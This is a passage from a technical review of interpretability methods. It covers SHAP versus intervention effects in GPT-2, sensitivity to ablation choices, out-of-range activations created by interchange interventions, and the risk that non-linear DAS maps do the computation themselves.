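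They then intervened on GPT-2 itself. Steering adds a fixed amount to a unit's activation, and ablation sets it to zero. The effect is the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". For 116 units, the rank correlations between the scores and the effects of steering were:

| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
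| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, small neural network | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP weakly predicted the size of the effects and did not predict their direction. For the small neural network, the attribution methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods cannot replace an intervention.

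The failure on direction follows largely from how the scores were averaged. For a linear classifier, a unit's SHAP score on one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation in a background sample. These scores were averaged over 2,000 sentences from the same dataset as the background, so the differences mostly cancel. For example, if a unit has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.50 over the 2,000 sentences, its averaged score is −0.10 when its average in the 100 background sentences is 0.55, and 0.10 when that average is 0.45. The score's sign therefore depends on which background sentences were sampled, whereas the weight always has the correct sign for the classifier.

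The SHAP scores explain the classifier, but the researchers' interventions test GPT-2. A unit may help the classifier recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". The results are a good reason not to use such scores as a guide to GPT-2, but they don't show that SHAP misdescribed the classifier.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change their sentiment and checked whether the scores picked out the units whose activations had changed. SHAP's AUROC was 0.79 when they added a clause expressing sentiment, but 0.52, close to guessing, when they deleted the only sentiment word. They suggest that deleting a word changes many units slightly. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that attributions detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

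### The score depends on the ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices behind every ablation of a circuit, including what replacement value to use, whether to replace nodes or edges, and at which words to replace them. Earlier papers made these choices differently. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), switching the ablation method can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

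Even when a circuit is known, test results can depend on which value replaces a component's activation. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero (zero ablation), some components outside their circuits affected the output, although replacing the same activations with averages had no effect. This could happen if a component always outputs 2 and a later layer relies on that 2. Copying the component's value from another input leaves it at 2, but setting it to zero changes the output. Gupta and colleagues say that their circuits may not be entirely correct, but they also say that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

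Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a less arbitrary replacement, the constant that harms the model's performance least. When Mueller and colleagues tested this with EAP on GPT-2's two-person task, the circuits it found had a CMD of 0.30, compared with 0.29 for average values and 0.03 for contrasting inputs. But the benchmark also scores circuits using contrasting inputs, which favours circuits found with them. On the network with a known circuit, contrasting inputs had the worst AUROC, 0.73 compared with 0.77 and 0.78 for the other two.

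Mueller and colleagues fix the contrasting input for every example because it partly defines the task. Replacing a name with a random one tests whether the model can tell the right person from a random one, while swapping the two people tests whether it can tell them apart. Fixing the input makes faithfulness scores comparable across methods, but each score supports only a claim about that contrast.

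### Activations the model never produces

An interchange intervention copies values that the model computed on real inputs, but it can combine them in ways that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it triggers computations that never occur on ordinary inputs.

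We can see the misleading case by storing the carry twice, as $a_1$ and $a_2$, which are both 5 with a carry and both 3 without. Let the output be

$$10(x_{10} + y_{10}) + r + 5(a_2 - 3) - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2 - a_1 - 1)$$

On ordinary inputs the last term is zero, so the network uses only $a_2$. For 17 + 25, copying only $a_1$ from 30 + 47 gives the combination (3, 5). The last term becomes −10 and the output becomes 32, as if $a_1$ held the carry that the network uses.

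Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models and made sure they stayed inactive on every test prompt. DAS often found them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their usual ranges, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended on those pathways. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, the share was at most 7%.

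On the pronoun task, two common distance measures of how unusual the altered activation looked did worse than guessing at identifying the misleading successes. Liu and Chen had more success by forcing the later units back into their usual ranges and checking whether the answer stayed the same. This test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units left their ranges, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

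In unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions. This suggests that pathways in which single units behave abnormally are rare. It doesn't show that pathways involving only unusual combinations are rare, because the test caught at most 2.6% of those when they were planted.

### Maps that do the computation themselves

Non-linear versions of DAS score higher, but they may find variables that the network doesn't compute. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm, so a successful alignment with such a map gives no information about the network.

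If a layer has copied the digits of 17 + 25 but not yet added them, a flexible map can still recode the ones digits, 7 and 5, as "last digit 2, carry 1". If we change the carry to 0 and translate back to digits, we might get 2 and 0. The network then adds 12 and 20 and outputs 32. The intervention succeeds even though the map computed the carry and the network only added two numbers.

A linear map is less able to do this. If we copy the sum of the ones digits from 30 + 47, the network receives digits that add up to 7 and outputs 37, so the test fails as it should. Muratore and Mathis keep their maps linear for this reason. But if a network stores a variable in a non-linear form, a linear search will miss it, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may have happened with the carry. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

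Arad and colleagues likewise warn that the competition's non-linear maps may themselves have learned the variables, and call for more controls. One control would be to fit the same map to a layer too early for the network to have computed a variable such as the carry in addition. If the map finds the carry there just as easily, its success in later layers is not evidence that the network computes a carry.
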